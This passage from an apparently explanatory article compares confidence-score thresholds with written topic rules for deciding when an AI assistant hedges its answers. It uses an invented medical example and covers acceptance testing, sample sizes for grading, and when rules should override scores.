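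With these thresholds, the assistant hedges the 226 medical answers that score 0.80 or less and the 74 non-medical answers that score 0.50, for a total of exactly 300 hedges.

| Method | Errors caught | Medical | Other | Right answers hedged | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge all medical answers | 75 | 75 | 0 | 225 | 75% |
| One threshold for all answers | 130 | 49 | 81 | 170 | 65% |
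| Thresholds set by stakes | 108 | 71 | 37 | 192 | 78% |

The combined policy covers slightly more harm than the rule and hedges 33 more wrong answers. It no longer hedges the 74 medical answers with a score of 0.95, only 4 of which are wrong, and instead hedges 74 other answers, 37 of which are wrong.

The plain rule is the best choice only if a medical error is more than about nine times as harmful as another error. Hedging the 74 high-scoring medical answers instead of the 74 low-scoring other answers would catch 4 more medical errors but miss 37 other errors. If a medical error is less than twice as harmful as another error, a single threshold is better than the combined policy, which hedges 110 medical answers scored 0.80, with 22 errors, instead of 110 other answers scored 0.60, with 44 errors.

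The best set of answers to hedge in this example doesn't change between those limits. A builder who thinks a medical error is three times as harmful and a reviewer who thinks it is eight times as harmful should therefore choose the same policy.

The advantage depends on how well the score separates correct from incorrect answers within each topic. If medical scores were no better than chance, dropping the hedge from 74 of the 300 medical answers would leave about 18 errors unhedged instead of 4. The combined policy would then cover about 64% of the harm, which is less than the rule covers. The builder therefore has to check this separation on medical answers alone before relaxing the rule for those with high scores.

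### An acceptance test

A builder can use a similar comparison to decide whether to replace or supplement a written rule with confidence scores. The builder should set the test conditions and the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

An assistant that hedges more answers will nearly always catch more errors, even if it hedges at random. The confidence scores and the written rules should therefore be compared with the same share of answers hedged. The builder sets the thresholds on one sample and applies them unchanged to another. If the two methods hedge different shares of the second sample, the comparison has to allow for the difference.

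The test sample should consist of answers from recent real conversations, produced with the same model, prompt and tools that users will get. Public test questions are a poor substitute because they differ from the questions users ask, and the model may have seen them in training. People should grade the answers, or at least check a sample of an automatic grader's grades.

Confidence scores can work well on average but fail for a particular topic or language. For each topic and language that matters to the product, the report should give the share of answers hedged, the share of errors caught and the accuracy of unhedged answers.

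Users will rely most on answers given without a hedge, so the builder should promise a minimum accuracy for those answers and test whether they meet it.

This last condition can conflict with the hedging budget. In the invented example, the combined policy leaves 700 answers unhedged, and 92 of them, or 13%, are wrong. With the single threshold, 10% of the unhedged answers are still wrong. To get close to 95% accuracy, the assistant would have to answer plainly only at a score of 0.95 and hedge 530 answers instead of 300. If that is too many, the builder has to improve the model or the score, add a search tool, or promise less.

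The error rate of plain answers can also differ by topic. Under the combined policy, about 5% of plain medical answers are wrong, compared with 14% of plain answers on other topics. The higher rate may be acceptable if the other topics are television series, but not if they include tax advice.

### How many answers to grade

Suppose the builder expects 95% of plain answers to be right and wants to measure this to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

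$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

or about 460 graded answers for each group. With five topics in four languages there are 20 groups, which need 9,200 answers. A cheaper design checks topics and languages separately. With 2,300 answers spread evenly, each topic has 460 and each language 575. This could miss a problem that affects only one topic in one language, such as medical answers in Hindi.

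To guarantee that accuracy is at least 95%, the builder needs an upper limit on the error rate that accounts for chance. Measuring accuracy to within 2 points is not enough. If 437 of 460 answers are right, the measured accuracy is exactly 95%, but the true figure could easily be 93%.

A builder who wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5% can accept at most 15 wrong answers in a test of 460 plain answers. An assistant with a true error rate of 5% would pass this test only about one time in twenty. One with a rate of 3% would pass about 70% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass nearly always. An assistant therefore needs a true error rate noticeably below 5% to pass reliably.

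Testing many groups also makes it likely that some will pass by luck. If all 20 groups had a true error rate of 5%, one would pass on average. The builder should require every important group to pass rather than pick out the groups that did well.

Comparing two policies takes fewer answers if both are tested on the same answers, because only the errors that one policy catches and the other misses affect the result. In the invented example, the score alone catches 81 errors that the rule misses, and the rule catches 26 that the score misses. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

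The comparison by harm is less certain. The 26 extra medical errors that the rule catches are worth 130 units, and the 81 extra errors that the score catches are worth 81, so the rule leads by 49 units. But the standard error is about 27 units, because a few more or fewer medical errors would change the total a lot. Even with 1,000 graded answers, the rule's lead is less than two standard errors. Reliably detecting the combined policy's smaller advantage would take several thousand answers. When harm matters more than the number of errors, most of the grading should go to the high-stakes topics.

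Passing this test shows that the assistant hedges the answers it should. Testing whether users act on the hedges requires an experiment with users, like the one in the previous section.

### When a rule should decide and when a score should

When a confidence score cannot detect the likely error, a written rule should decide what the assistant tells users. Facts that changed after training are the clearest case, because the model may still assign full confidence to the old fact. The builder should also rely on rules when there are no graded answers from real use, or when nobody has checked the scores since the model was last updated.

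A written rule should also override the confidence score when an error could cause very high or irreversible harm. Under the 2025 Spec, when the assistant asks the user to confirm a sensitive or irreversible action, it should state what it will send and to whom. An agent about to make a large payment should ask for confirmation even if its confidence score is 0.99, because the question takes seconds and the score may be wrong. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its constitution, favouring firm rules when errors are serious enough for predictability to matter, or when there is reason to doubt the model's judgement. OpenAI defends its default rules partly on the grounds that they make the assistant more predictable.

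An assistant should use a confidence score to decide what to tell users when errors are spread over many topics and do similar amounts of harm, because topic rules give users little protection from such errors. The score also has to pass the acceptance test for the type of answer being scored, and its threshold should reflect the stakes.

When a written rule and a high confidence score conflict, the rule can usually override the score if it adds caution. For example, an assistant asked about a child's paracetamol dose can always tell the parent to check the label, even if its score is 0.98. The reminder will be unnecessary on most answers, but that harm is small compared with the harm of an overdose.

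A rule that removes caution needs a stronger justification than one that adds it, because removing caution can hide a real error. Such a rule is justified when someone has checked the content independently of the model. If an assistant takes a poison helpline's number from a verified list, it should give the number plainly even if the model's confidence score is only 0.6, because hedging could delay help in an emergency. Without such a check, the assistant should not state a low-scoring answer plainly just because the topic seems harmless.

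Rules and scores can also control different parts of the message. A rule can require every medical answer to name a source, while the score determines whether the assistant also says that it is unsure. In the invented example, half of the medical answers scored 0.50 are wrong, and about one in twenty of those scored 0.95 are. A source is useful for both groups, but only the answers scored 0.50 need a warning that they may well be wrong.
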